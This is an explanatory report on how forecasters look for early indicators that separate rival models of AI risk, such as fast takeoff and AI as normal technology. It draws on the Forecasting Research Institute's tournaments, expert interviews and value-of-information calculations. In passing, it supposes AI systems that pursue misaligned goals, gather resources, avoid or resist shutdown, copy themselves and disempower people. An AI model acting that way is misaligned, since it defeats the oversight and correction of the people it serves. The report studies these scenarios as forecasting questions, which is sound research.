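# Early observable indicators that distinguish competing models of AI risk

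## The rival models of AI risk and what counts as an early indicator

Some researchers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe this century, possibly human extinction, while others think this very unlikely. Each forecast rests on a model of AI risk, which is an account of how advanced AI would or would not lead to catastrophe. Forecasting researchers look for early indicators of which model is right. An indicator is an event or measurement that people can observe well before the final outcome, and to which the rival models assign different probabilities. Indicators have been hard to find because people with opposite views of the distant future often make similar predictions for the next few years.

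The Forecasting Research Institute faced this difficulty in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast the dangers that AI, nuclear weapons and disease pose to humanity, along with dozens of shorter-range events. Eighty were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts up to about two years ahead. The other 89 were experts on AI and the other dangers. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and read each other's. Since nobody can yet score a forecast for 2100, the organizers paid bonuses to participants who gave persuasive reasons and correctly predicted what the others would forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together bring the two groups to good shared predictions.

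AI experts and superforecasters did not converge, and few participants changed their minds about anything. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, experts and superforecasters differed more on AI than on any other topic, measured in percentage points.

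Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute compared the participants most and least concerned about AI, it found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-range indicators. Where the groups differed, the gap was sometimes modest: experts expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, said the tournament's most puzzling scientific question was why rational people with money at stake did not converge after months of debate and millions of words. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), argues that this is less puzzling if people look for confirming evidence when they are less likely to be embarrassed by their scores. Strong proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for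 the long range but not for the short. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had come due by mid-2025.

The experts were not a fair sample of their professions. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of Effective Altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% figure is therefore a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. The puzzle remains, though, because it depends only on two groups agreeing about 2030 and disagreeing about 2100.

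A simpler explanation is that the tournament used the wrong questions. Its organizers chose them, and nobody had tested whether the answers would change anyone's view of extinction risk. So in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people from a concerned group, who gave AI catastrophe by 2100 a high probability, and 11 from a skeptical group, who gave it a very low one, and asked them to find the questions that would separate their views themselves. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results and includes participants' own accounts of what they think would happen and why.

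### Four models in dispute

**Fast takeoff.** The decisive event in this model is the automation of AI research. While humans still do some of that research, they limit its pace, and progress speeds up only moderately. Once AI systems do all of it, each generation helps build the next one faster, and AI goes rapidly from roughly human-level to far superhuman. Society then has little time to respond, and controls that worked on weaker systems fail on stronger ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, hold a version of this view. They think AI research is more likely than not to be fully automated within a decade.

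**AI as normal technology.** Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who named this model, expect AI to affect society about as much, and about as quickly, as electricity or the internet did. In their view, a new capability changes little until firms and public bodies adopt it, which means building new workflows and dealing with many kinds of rare error. Very capable systems would also have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. They expect humans to keep supervising AI and deciding how to use it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay with the *AI 2027* writers published in Asterisk, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their model will have failed if AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do arrives and goes into use within ten years.

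**Misaligned goals as the default.** A misaligned AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. In this model, ordinary training produces such systems unless someone finds a way to prevent it. A capable system with almost any aim will find it useful to gather resources and avoid shutdown, which researchers call instrumental convergence. If the system is capable enough, these intermediate goals bring it into conflict with people. One concerned participant in the 2023 project described human survival and autonomy as a "very narrow and delicate target" that AI systems will miss unless developers aim them at it. Others added that years of work by competent people had brought little progress, and that commercial and political rivalry would push companies to go ahead regardless.

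**Misalignment as a visible, correctable fault.** In this model, AI systems also misbehave, but they do so early, while they are weak, and people notice. Developers then test, restrict and retrain them, much as engineers have fixed other dangerous machines. For a catastrophe to happen, that process would have to fail many times, and the AI would then have to kill people in even the most remote parts of the earth. Skeptical participants saw no strong evidence that AI systems would want to do this. One complained that AI experts undervalue "very good but not perfect guardrails".

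The two sides of the argument about goals use the same kind of reasoning but disagree about which outcome happens if nobody does anything special. Skeptics list the steps that would lead to extinction, give each a modest probability, and multiply these to get a tiny overall probability. A concerned participant replied that "non-extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that survival also requires many things to go right.

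The fast-takeoff and normal-technology models differ on speed. The other two models differ on what AI systems will try to do, and a person can combine either view of speed with either view of goals. For example, someone may expect AI research to automate itself within a few years and still expect the resulting systems to do as they are told. Someone else may expect AI to spread slowly over decades while hidden faults in its aims accumulate. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with *AI 2027* that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will go on being misaligned, often in ways that tests miss, but they disagree with it about whether other means of control will hold.

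In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) treated timing and danger as separate beliefs when they chose people to interview about AI risk. They looked for interviewees in four categories, based on whether a person expected transformative AI within 30 years or later, and whether they put the risk of extinction above or below 10%. Their experts clustered in the category with short timelines and high risk, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10%. This may be partly because the researchers recruited through their funders and contacts. A timeline also differs from a takeoff speed, since AI could arrive late and then advance abruptly.

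The 2023 dispute is partly about speed. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*, drawing on an interview with Ezra Karger, also reports that skeptics tend to expect gradual change while concerned experts expect abrupt shifts. An indicator of speed can therefore provide good evidence about when a danger would arrive, but very little about whether AI systems will have dangerous aims.

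### Ultimate questions, cruxes and red flags

Researchers call the distant outcome in dispute the ultimate question, or U. People who argue about "AI catastrophe" without defining U may be arguing about different events. In the XPT, extinction included any fall in the human population below 5,000. In the 2023 project, U was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population under a million, or world output under a trillion dollars a year, for a million years. The median skeptic's initial forecast for this was 0.1%. When the question was instead whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the skeptics' median was 1% and the concerned group's was 32%.

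A crux (C) is a question whose answer would change someone's forecast of another question (U). McCaslin and colleagues give the example of forecasting whether climate change will kill or displace more than two billion people by 2100. The average global temperature in 2040 is a reasonable crux for this question, because knowing it would improve the forecast, though much would remain uncertain. A strong crux has both a large effect on the forecast and a fair chance of going either way. Two measures, the value of information and the value of discrimination, quantify a crux's strength.

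People also use "crux" for any event that would shock them. Rosenberg and colleagues instead call an event a red flag if it would greatly alarm a forecaster, however unlikely the forecaster thinks it is. One example from their project is a pair of escalating AI disasters by 2030. The first would kill at least 10,000 people or do a billion dollars of damage within three days. The second, within three years of the first, would be ten times worse on one of those measures. If both happened, the median skeptic's forecast of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median skeptic gave the pair only about a 0.25% chance, and so expected to learn almost nothing by waiting to see whether both disasters happened.

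Operationalization means turning a vague event, such as "AI starts causing serious accidents", into a question with exact conditions for a yes or no, as the disaster question does. A precise question can still be a poor test of the idea behind it. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important to AI risk. But when the researchers asked whether there would be four peer-reviewed examples of it by 2030, the answer would not have changed the median forecaster's view of U at all in either group. Some forecasters thought such examples were too easy to produce, and one said their numbers were "extremely sensitive to what counts/who's judging".

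### Three tests of a useful indicator

An indicator is useful only if the rival models assign it different probabilities, people can observe it early enough to act, and both sides agree in advance on how it will be judged.

The usual measure of the difference in probabilities is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation under one model divided by its probability under another. Suppose an event has a 60% chance under fast takeoff and a 20% chance under AI as normal technology. The ratio is three, so anyone who sees the event should triple their odds of fast takeoff against AI as normal technology. Even a frightening event should leave the odds unchanged if the ratio is one.

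An indicator that distinguishes the models well may come too late to be useful. Mass deaths that AI systems caused on their own initiative would clearly separate the models about goals, but they would come late. Events before 2030 leave more time to respond, but much could still change in the seven decades from then to 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues give this as one reason the near-term cruxes in their project were weak. An indicator must also be visible. An AI company could automate its own research without telling anyone, which would hide the most important indicator of a fast takeoff. Both camps in the Asterisk essay call such secret gains dangerous and want companies to disclose capability trends and safety incidents.

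The idea of agreeing on how to judge evidence comes from adversarial collaboration, a research method in which opponents first show that they can state each other's views fairly and then decide together what evidence would change each side's mind. Without the second step, an event can occur without changing either side's opinion. For example, someone who already fears AI and a skeptic could both answer yes to "Will an AI resist being shut down?" and keep their opinions. The first may imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while the skeptic may imagine a laboratory curiosity that barely meets the wording.

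Who judges an indicator also matters. One question in the 2023 project asked whether a theoretical solution to the alignment problem would exist by 2030, as decided by a panel that the concerned group would choose. A yes would have lowered the concerned group's median forecast of catastrophe to 2% but left the skeptics' median unchanged. Skeptics may have put little weight on theory, but a panel chosen by the other side is unlikely to have helped. The project handled a question about AI regulation better, by having a panel with equal numbers of nominees from each camp settle any ambiguity.

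An event can satisfy the conditions on timing and judging and still be useless as an indicator if both groups consider it about equally likely. The project asked whether an AI would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of code without a bug before 2030, with conditions taken from the forecasting platform Metaculus. The median concerned participant gave this a 65% chance and the median skeptic 70%, even though AI systems are software and one that programs this well might soon help to build its successor. The likelihood ratio is 0.65 divided by 0.70, or about 0.93. An observer who began with even odds between the two groups' views and then saw the event would give the concerned view 48% and the skeptical view 52%. Even that small shift is not meaningful, because the numbers are ten-minute forecasts from 11 people in each group.

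The groups' forecasts of catastrophe show the same pattern. The median concerned forecast would be 25% if the event happened, the same as at the start of the project, and 16% if it didn't. The median skeptical forecast would be 0.12% either way.

Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems, also do little to distinguish the models that disagree about speed. In the Asterisk essay, both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would match or beat human experts on all the capability benchmarks that the leading companies were then reporting, and perhaps on the first three versions of the reasoning test ARC-AGI too. Kapoor and Narayanan did not think such scores would show that AI could do a software engineer's job. The *AI 2027* writers agreed that scores overstate real usefulness but thought the gap was smaller, and they took a few benchmarks of AI research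 work as serious evidence of how near automation was. To tell the two models apart, an observer would have to measure the gap between scores and usefulness by watching what AI systems get done in workplaces and laboratories.

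## How to calculate what an indicator would reveal

Bayes' rule shows how far an observation should move someone between two rival models. For models M1 and M2 and an event E, its odds form is:

P(M1|E) / P(M2|E) = [P(M1) / P(M2)] × [P(E|M1) / P(E|M2)]

P(M1|E) is the probability of M1 given that E has happened. The left side is the odds after the observation, the first bracket is the odds before it, and the second bracket is the likelihood ratio. The event in the earlier example has a 60% chance under fast takeoff and a 20% chance under AI as normal technology. An observer who considers only these two models and starts at even odds will move to three to one in favor of fast takeoff after seeing the event, which is a probability of 75%.

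If the deadline passes without the event, the observer uses the chances of its not happening, which are 40% under fast takeoff and 80% under the competing model. The ratio is one half, and the probability of fast takeoff drops to 33%.

A "no" is usually weaker evidence than a "yes", because people tend to propose indicators that would be surprising under any model. Suppose an event has a 10% chance under fast takeoff and 1% under normal technology. For an observer who starts at 50% on each model, a yes raises the probability of fast takeoff to 91%, while a no lowers it only to 48%. Ten independent noes of this size would lower it to 28%, and an observer who notices only the events that happen will miss that decline. When both models make an event nearly certain, a no is stronger evidence than a yes.

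### How far a forecaster can expect to move

Before the deadline, the observer in the first example gives the event a 40% chance, the average of 60% and 20%. They therefore expect to end at 75% with probability 0.4 and at 33% with probability 0.6. The average of those is 50%, exactly where they started. The same holds for any coherent forecaster, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the principle its name. For an ultimate question U and a crux C:

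P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Anyone who expects the evidence to raise their forecast on average should already have raised it. If the evidence is likely to move the forecast slightly in one direction, it must also have a small chance of moving it a lot in the other.

The equation also limits the probability a skeptic can give to an event that would greatly raise their forecast. Its last term cannot be negative, so P(C) can be at most P(U) / P(U|C). Someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would take them to 1%, and can give the full 10% only if their forecast would drop to zero when the event didn't happen. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) states the general rule that nobody should give more than a 50% chance to their forecast later doubling, or more than 10% to its rising tenfold. McCaslin and colleagues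 point out that a forecaster who starts at one in a million has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever reaching 0.1%.

Downward moves have much looser limits. A person at 25% can coherently assign up to an 83% chance to falling to 10%, if they would otherwise become certain of catastrophe. A concerned forecaster can therefore expect to be substantially reassured, while a skeptic at 0.1% cannot expect to become substantially worried. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as one reason questions about the years before 2030 explained so little of the dispute in their project.

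A forecaster can still predict which way their estimate will probably move. Suppose someone whose estimate is 10% thinks there is an 80% chance that the next AI model will be impressive. They would move to 12% if it is and 2% if it isn't. They will probably become more worried, but the probability-weighted average of the two possible estimates is still 10%. Carlsmith argues that some reasonable people should expect to become more worried over several years, because they see a small danger that depends on a likely event, such as the arrival of very capable AI. Their worry would grow as that event approached and ease only if it passed safely.

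Forecasters often break the averaging rule. McCaslin and colleagues found that many at first rated catastrophe together with the crux as more likely than catastrophe overall, and their survey prompted those people to revise. Rosenberg and colleagues dropped 13 incoherent observations, about 2% of the total. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, prefers to keep such answers. In one of her examples, an expert first forecasts 10%, then thinks about a related event and gives conditional forecasts that imply 13%. Molly takes the mismatch as a sign that the event matters, since thinking about it changed the expert's mind.

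### Value of information

The value of information (VOI) measures how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a forecaster called Alice, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, she will raise her forecast of catastrophe to 28%.

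Under the averaging rule, Alice's forecast if the answer is no is (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%. The researchers calculated the real participants' forecasts for a no in the same way, because they had asked only for forecasts given a yes. Alice's numbers also imply that she expects to see these capabilities in 49% of the futures that end in catastrophe and in 31.5% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.56.

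To score the two possible moves, the researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard statistical measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For an old forecast p and a new forecast r, it is:

D(r‖p) = r ln(r/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − p))

The formula comes from the logarithmic scoring rule, under which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. D(r‖p) is the improvement in score that someone who now believes r expects from having given up p. VOI is the average of this improvement over the two possible answers. For Alice:

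- If the answer is yes, D = 0.28 ln(0.28/0.20) + 0.72 ln(0.72/0.80) = 0.01835.
- If the answer is no, D = 0.157 ln(0.157/0.20) + 0.843 ln(0.843/0.80) = 0.00615.
- VOI = 0.35 × 0.01835 + 0.65 × 0.00615 = 0.0104.

That figure is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The Forecasting Research Institute's reports use base-10 logarithms, which make it 0.0045.

Both numbers are hard to interpret until Alice compares them with the most she could learn. The best possible crux would be U itself, which would tell her for certain whether the catastrophe was coming. She gives a 20% chance to hearing yes, which would give her ln(1/0.20) nats of information, and an 80% chance to hearing no, which would give her ln(1/0.80) nats. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.500 nats. This is the entropy of her forecast, the usual measure of how uncertain it is. Dividing 0.0104 by 0.500 gives the percent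 of maximum (POM), which is 2.08%. The POM is the same for any base of logarithm, because the base cancels out in the division.

Even large changes of mind produce a low POM, so a POM of 2% can mean more than it sounds. For example, someone at 25% might give a crux a 20% chance, and would fall to 6.2% if the answer is yes and rise to 29.7% if it is no. Their POM is about 5%. Someone at 1% might give a crux the same chance, and would rise to 3.37% if the answer is yes and fall to 0.41% if it is no. Their POM is about 9.5%.

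The score also depends heavily on how likely the crux is. If Alice gave the dangerous capabilities only a 2% chance but would still update to 28% on seeing them, her POM would fall from 2.08% to about 0.08%. This is why red flags tend to have a low VOI.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. But VOI, calculated by KL divergence, is still almost nine times larger for the move from 15% to 18%. The order reverses only when VOI is divided by entropy, which is the maximum VOI for that person. The smaller move is then worth 4.9% of the maximum and the larger one 0.8%. A skeptic at 0.1% has a maximum VOI about 70 times smaller than that of a concerned forecaster at 25%, so comparisons between the two groups depend a good deal on whether one uses VOI or its share of the maximum.

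When forecasts are coherent, VOI equals mutual information, which is how Molly presents it. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about U from learning C. McCaslin and colleagues also describe the divergence after a yes as a reduction in entropy, but only the average is sure to be a reduction. A yes would tell Alice something about U but leave her less certain, because 28% is closer to 50% than 20% is.

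### Value of discrimination

The answer to a question can inform two people without reducing their disagreement. The value of discrimination, or VOD, is how much their disagreement about U should shrink, on average, once they know the answer to C.

The calculation needs a measure of disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues add together what each person would gain in log score by switching to the other's forecast if the other were right. For forecasts p and q, that is D(p‖q) + D(q‖p), which simplifies to:

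(p − q) × (logit p − logit q)

The logit of p is the logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the measure is the gap in probability times the gap in log odds.

In the researchers' example of an excellent crux, Alice now gives extinction from AI a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Both expect extinction if AI has transformed the pace of economic growth by 2030, and both consider extinction almost impossible otherwise.

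| Forecast | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction (U) | 1% | 40% |
| Transformative growth (C) | 1% | 44% |
| Extinction if there is transformative growth | 90% | 90% |
| Extinction if there isn't | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Their disagreement today is 0.39 × 4.19, or 1.634 nats. If the growth happens, both go to 90% and the disagreement is zero. If it doesn't, they are 0.6 percentage points apart, and the disagreement is 0.012 nats.

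To average these cases, the researchers combine Alice's and Bob's probabilities for C by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which is the square root of their product. Alice's odds are 0.0101 and Bob's are 0.786, so the mean is 0.089, which corresponds to a probability of 8.2%. The expected disagreement is 0.918 × 0.012, or 0.011. VOD is 1.634 − 0.011 = 1.623, and dividing by the original disagreement gives a POM of 99.3%, which means Alice and Bob disagree about extinction almost entirely because they disagree about whether the growth is coming.

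A crux is convergent if its VOD is positive and divergent if its VOD is negative. When a crux is divergent, the two people should expect to disagree more once they know the answer. For example, suppose Alice stays at 1% whatever the answer, while Bob, now at 40%, would move to 10% if it is yes and 70% if it is no, and both think the two answers equally likely. The gap between them will be either 9 or 69 percentage points. The average gap is 39 points, the same as today, but the logarithmic measure gives more weight to the wider gap, and the POM is −21.5%.

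More generally, if two coherent forecasters give C the same probability, VOD cannot be positive. Each person's possible future forecasts must average to their present one, and since both use the same probabilities of C as weights, the difference between their forecasts must also average to the present difference. A crux can therefore be expected to narrow a disagreement only if the two people disagree about how likely the crux is. Many of the questions that both sides call important fail this test, and the bug-free code question, with forecasts of 65% and 70%, nearly fails it.

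Using a compromise probability can produce a POM that neither person should expect. In another example from Rosenberg and colleagues, one person is 99% sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, will arrive, and puts the probability of doom at 60% whether it does or not. The other gives AGI a 1% chance, and puts doom at 60% with AGI and 0.4% without it. The geometric mean of their odds on AGI is even, so the POM of about 40% rests on a 50% chance of AGI that neither accepts. By their own probabilities, the first person should expect the disagreement to vanish almost completely. The second should expect it to grow by about 18%, because they think AGI probably won't arrive, which would make them slightly more skeptical of doom. In the growth example, the choice of weights hardly matters, since Alice and Bob would agree after either answer.

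The researchers also tried a variant of value of information (VOI) that keeps the two groups' views separate. They combined one group's updates with the other group's probability for C to see how much each group expects the other to learn. When this differs greatly from how much the other group expects to learn, the two groups have something to bet on.

### What the scores leave out

All these figures are people's predictions of how they would change their own minds, and there is little evidence on how accurate such predictions are. Rosenberg and colleagues found some reason to doubt them in their own project. Concerned participants often expected policy changes to have little effect on their forecasts. Yet six of the 11 lowered their forecasts during the two months, and three of those six cited the new attention that governments and the public were paying to AI risk. Answers also changed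 with the time spent on them. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant expected to move to 37% after a pair of escalating AI disasters. When participants spent about an hour on the same question, the figure was 17%, below where they had started.

VOI and VOD also score one crux at a time, and the scores can't simply be added. Two questions that nearly always get the same answer are worth little more together than either is alone. Other questions are worth more together than their separate scores suggest. A forecaster may barely change their risk estimate after a serious AI accident if they expect strict controls to follow, or after weak regulation if nothing has gone wrong, but an accident followed by no response could alarm them. Whether two questions overlap can also depend on the forecaster. Molly imagines one who thinks in terms of general "institutional competence",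 for whom questions about two different crises are nearly the same question. Another forecaster judges the government's ability separately in each crisis and would need both answers. Researchers can ask about combinations directly, but each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of scenarios, so four questions already require 16.

The scores also depend on how people interpret a condition. When asked "What is your forecast if the government regulates AI?", people may imagine the same world with regulation added and estimate what the regulation would cause. Or they may imagine learning that regulation has passed, and also consider what this suggests about how the world has gone. The two interpretations can shift the forecast in opposite directions.

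Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be alarming, with a 40% risk of catastrophe without regulation, and an 80% chance that it turns out to be calm, with a 5% risk. Regulation cuts the risk by a quarter in either case. Governments pass it 70% of the time if AI is alarming and 10% of the time if it is calm. The overall forecast of catastrophe is then 10.5%. Someone who learns that regulation has passed should raise that forecast to about 20%, because regulation is a sign that AI is alarming. But regulation still lowers the risk, from 12% if governments never pass it to 9% if they always do.

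Rosenberg and colleagues asked for forecasts "conditional on this question resolving positively" and concluded from participants' reasoning that most had treated the condition as evidence about the world. McCaslin and colleagues didn't require causal links either. This is the right reading for an indicator, since an observer in 2030 will see whatever happens along with its causes. But it means that neither a high VOI for a policy question nor the direction in which people would update indicates whether the policy would help.

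Finally, VOI measures changes in belief, which may not affect any decision. One skeptic in the 2023 project wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance should lead to the same policy, because both were "too damn high". If a government agreed, an indicator that moved it between these forecasts would score very well without changing its policy. An indicator that moved a forecast from 9% to 11% would have a tiny score, but it could change the decision of a government that would act only above 10%. To value an indicator for decisions, we would also need to know the available actions, their costs, and whether the result would come in time to choose between them.

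### Choosing between models and settling an argument

People look for early indicators to learn which model is right and to reduce disagreement. An indicator can do one without the other.

An indicator is useful for finding out which model is right when its likelihood ratio is far from one and the probabilities behind it are sound. Such evidence favors the true model on average, even though an observer who doesn't know which model is true can't expect to move in a particular direction. The blog post *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* explains how both can hold. In its example, two models start at 50% each, and the true one rises to 60% on average. With even starting odds, a model's average gain when it is true equals its average loss when its rival is true. The same applies to the event with a 60% chance under fast takeoff and a 20% chance under normal technology. An observer who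 starts at even odds will on average end at 58% for fast takeoff if it is true, and at 42% if normal technology is true.

VOD does not take the truth into account in this way. Two people can converge because they trust the same mistaken panel, so a question that would bring them into complete agreement may still be a poor guide to what will happen.

Good evidence can also widen a disagreement for a while. If Alice, who starts at 1%, and Bob, who starts at 40%, see something that both consider ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, Alice goes to 9% and Bob to 87%. The gap between them doubles from 39 percentage points to 78, even though they interpret the evidence the same way. After two more independent observations of the same strength, Alice would be at 91% and Bob at 99.9%. If all three observations had pointed the other way, both would be below 0.1%. This eventual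 agreement depends on Alice and Bob using the same likelihood ratio, which people with different models of AI risk often don't.

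## Finding indicators by interviewing experts

Someone has to write a question before anyone can calculate its VOI. To get questions from people who had already thought hard about AI risk, McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters between May 2022 and October 2023. They asked each person to build a conditional tree, which is a series of possible events with a new forecast of the ultimate question at each one. The ultimate question was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100.

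### From interview to question

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee began by giving a forecast of extinction, and the interviewer did not ask for the reasoning. After they discussed what might raise or lower the risk, the interviewer named a date, often 2030, and asked what could happen by then that would raise the forecast most. The event had to be at least 10% likely, which ruled out most red flags. The interviewee listed several candidates, picked the best or joined some with "and" or "or", and said what their forecast would be if it happened. They repeated this for later dates, typically 2050 and 2070, following a path of rising danger. People who started with a very high forecast looked for reassuring events instead. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose event led to one of the most valuable questions.

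The researchers reported several problems with their interviews. Their original dates were too late for people who expected rapid progress, so they began letting interviewees choose the dates. Interviewees tended to suggest dramatic events that were unlikely to happen. Some, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format, and their ideas were hard or impossible to turn into questions. The interviewers also neglected to ask how likely each event was, although VOI depends on it.

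A team of question writers then turned the experts' statements, which might be as vague as "major progress in interpretability" (the study of how AI systems work internally), into specific questions. They drafted several versions of each question, compared how much of the expert's meaning each version kept, and looked for cases in which it would give the wrong answer. They also considered how easy it would be to settle and to read. If an event looked almost certain or almost impossible, they adjusted a threshold or removed a condition, because asking about such an event has little VOI. They ended up with 75 questions, though they never finished the wording of some.

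Eight superforecasters, who on average gave extinction a 0.25% chance, spent about a minute on each question. Based partly on these quick answers, the researchers chose 11 interview questions for a longer survey, and they later added two more. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of these. They estimated how likely the answer was to be yes, and what their forecast of extinction would be if it was. Eleven concerned experts, whose average forecast of extinction was 17%, each answered three or six randomly selected questions.

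### A worked branch

In early 2024, seven of the superforecasters also considered four of the highest-scoring questions together. They gave a probability to each of the 16 possible combinations of answers, and a forecast of extinction for each combination. One branch of the averaged tree, simplified to two of the questions, runs as follows:

- **Starting point.** The forecast of extinction by 2100 is 0.94%.
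- **By 2030: yes.** Enough members of an expert panel agree that people will be able to create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction, and that it would probably cost less than $5 million.
- **By 2050: yes.** AI systems kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and experts judge that the world's response has barely reduced the risk of a repeat.
- **End of the branch.** The forecast of extinction by 2100 is 6.21%.

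The superforecasters gave this pair of events a 2.82% chance. Multiplying that by 6.21%, their forecast of extinction if both events happen, gives 0.175%, almost a fifth of their total extinction risk of 0.94%. If at least one of the events did not happen, their forecast would be (0.94% − 0.175%) / 0.9718, or 0.79%. For a single forecaster with these numbers, learning whether both events would happen has a POM of about 3.7%.

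With all four questions in the tree, the worst combination of answers would multiply the superforecasters' forecast by 10.7, and the best would multiply it by about 0.3.

### How informative the questions were

To see whether the interviews were worthwhile, McCaslin and colleagues compared their 13 questions with 10 of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. By the superforecasters' scores, nine of the 13 were more informative than every platform question. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025). A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if there were no real difference. Among later questions, they were 11 times as informative on average, but that gap was not statistically significant (p = .10).

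The table gives the mean POM for some of the questions. Each expert score comes from only four to six people, and the researchers did not ask the experts every question.

| Question | Due | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffectual | 2050 | 6.34% | – |
| "Administrative disempowerment": AI shuts many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or work | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
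| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI after it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens are feasible and cheap | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI spending is high, alignment is hard and politicians pay little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the core problems of aligning superintelligence (platform question) | 2027 | 0.28% | – |
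| AI matches graduate students in a two-hour test (platform question) | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Even the winning scores are low. A superforecaster with a POM of 6.34% expects the answer, which would come in 2050, to remove about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction. The best question due by 2030 would remove less than 4%. The platform questions were easy to beat, since people usually write them out of interest in the answers, not to learn about extinction. Two of the popular ones, on whether AI could generate a high-quality film in 2028 and whether a language model would beat a top chess player, scored 0.00%.

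The highest averages also depend on very few people. One superforecaster gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance but would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which gives a POM of 25%. The other seven averaged about 0.5%. Without that person's answer, the average for the near-term interview questions would be about a third lower. The question about a million deaths also has its place in the table because of one strong opinion. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant difference between any two questions, so the table is better read as a list of candidates than as a ranking.

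Somewhat better evidence suggests that the concerned experts expected to learn more from later events. Their average POM was 5.9% for questions due in 2040 or later and 0.63% for those due by 2030 (p = .043). They also tended to value questions about alignment, while the superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm. If the timing difference holds in larger samples, anyone who wants to know by 2030 which side is right will find few questions that would change the concerned experts' views much.

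The same answer could even move the two groups' forecasts in opposite directions. If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the experts would on average multiply their forecast of extinction by 1.5, and the superforecasters would multiply theirs by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there was no AGI at all. The question allows this reading because the answer is yes both in a world without AGI and in a world with only misaligned AGI.

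Administrative disempowerment, a warning shot (an alarming AI event short of catastrophe), would nearly double the experts' forecast of extinction. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why it wouldn't lower the risk by making governments and companies take the danger seriously. The institute replied that very few experts had answered, and that they might not expect this particular kind of harm to provoke a useful response. In the institute's adversarial collaboration, a group concerned about AI risk, with many of the same members, thought that a pair of escalating disasters would lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

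### The price of precision

The administrative disempowerment question shows what an idea can gain and lose when someone writes exact conditions for it.

| What the expert said | What the forecasters saw |
|---|---|
| By 2030, AI locks "lots of people" out of control of their own destiny in some important administrative domain. This causes significant harm, and the response is inadequate. | By 2030, AI systems in some country do at least one of these things: keep 1% of the population from a non-trivial part of their money for a year, or freeze assets worth 0.5% of GDP for as long; stop 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a democracy's national election; restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months; restrict internet access for more than 10% of the population for three months; legally bar more than 5% of citizens from certain housing or jobs for a year. |

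Forecasters can work with the version on the right because they can look up how often such things already happen. The question writers also supplied some figures. For example, about 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction, so 5% would be a large change.

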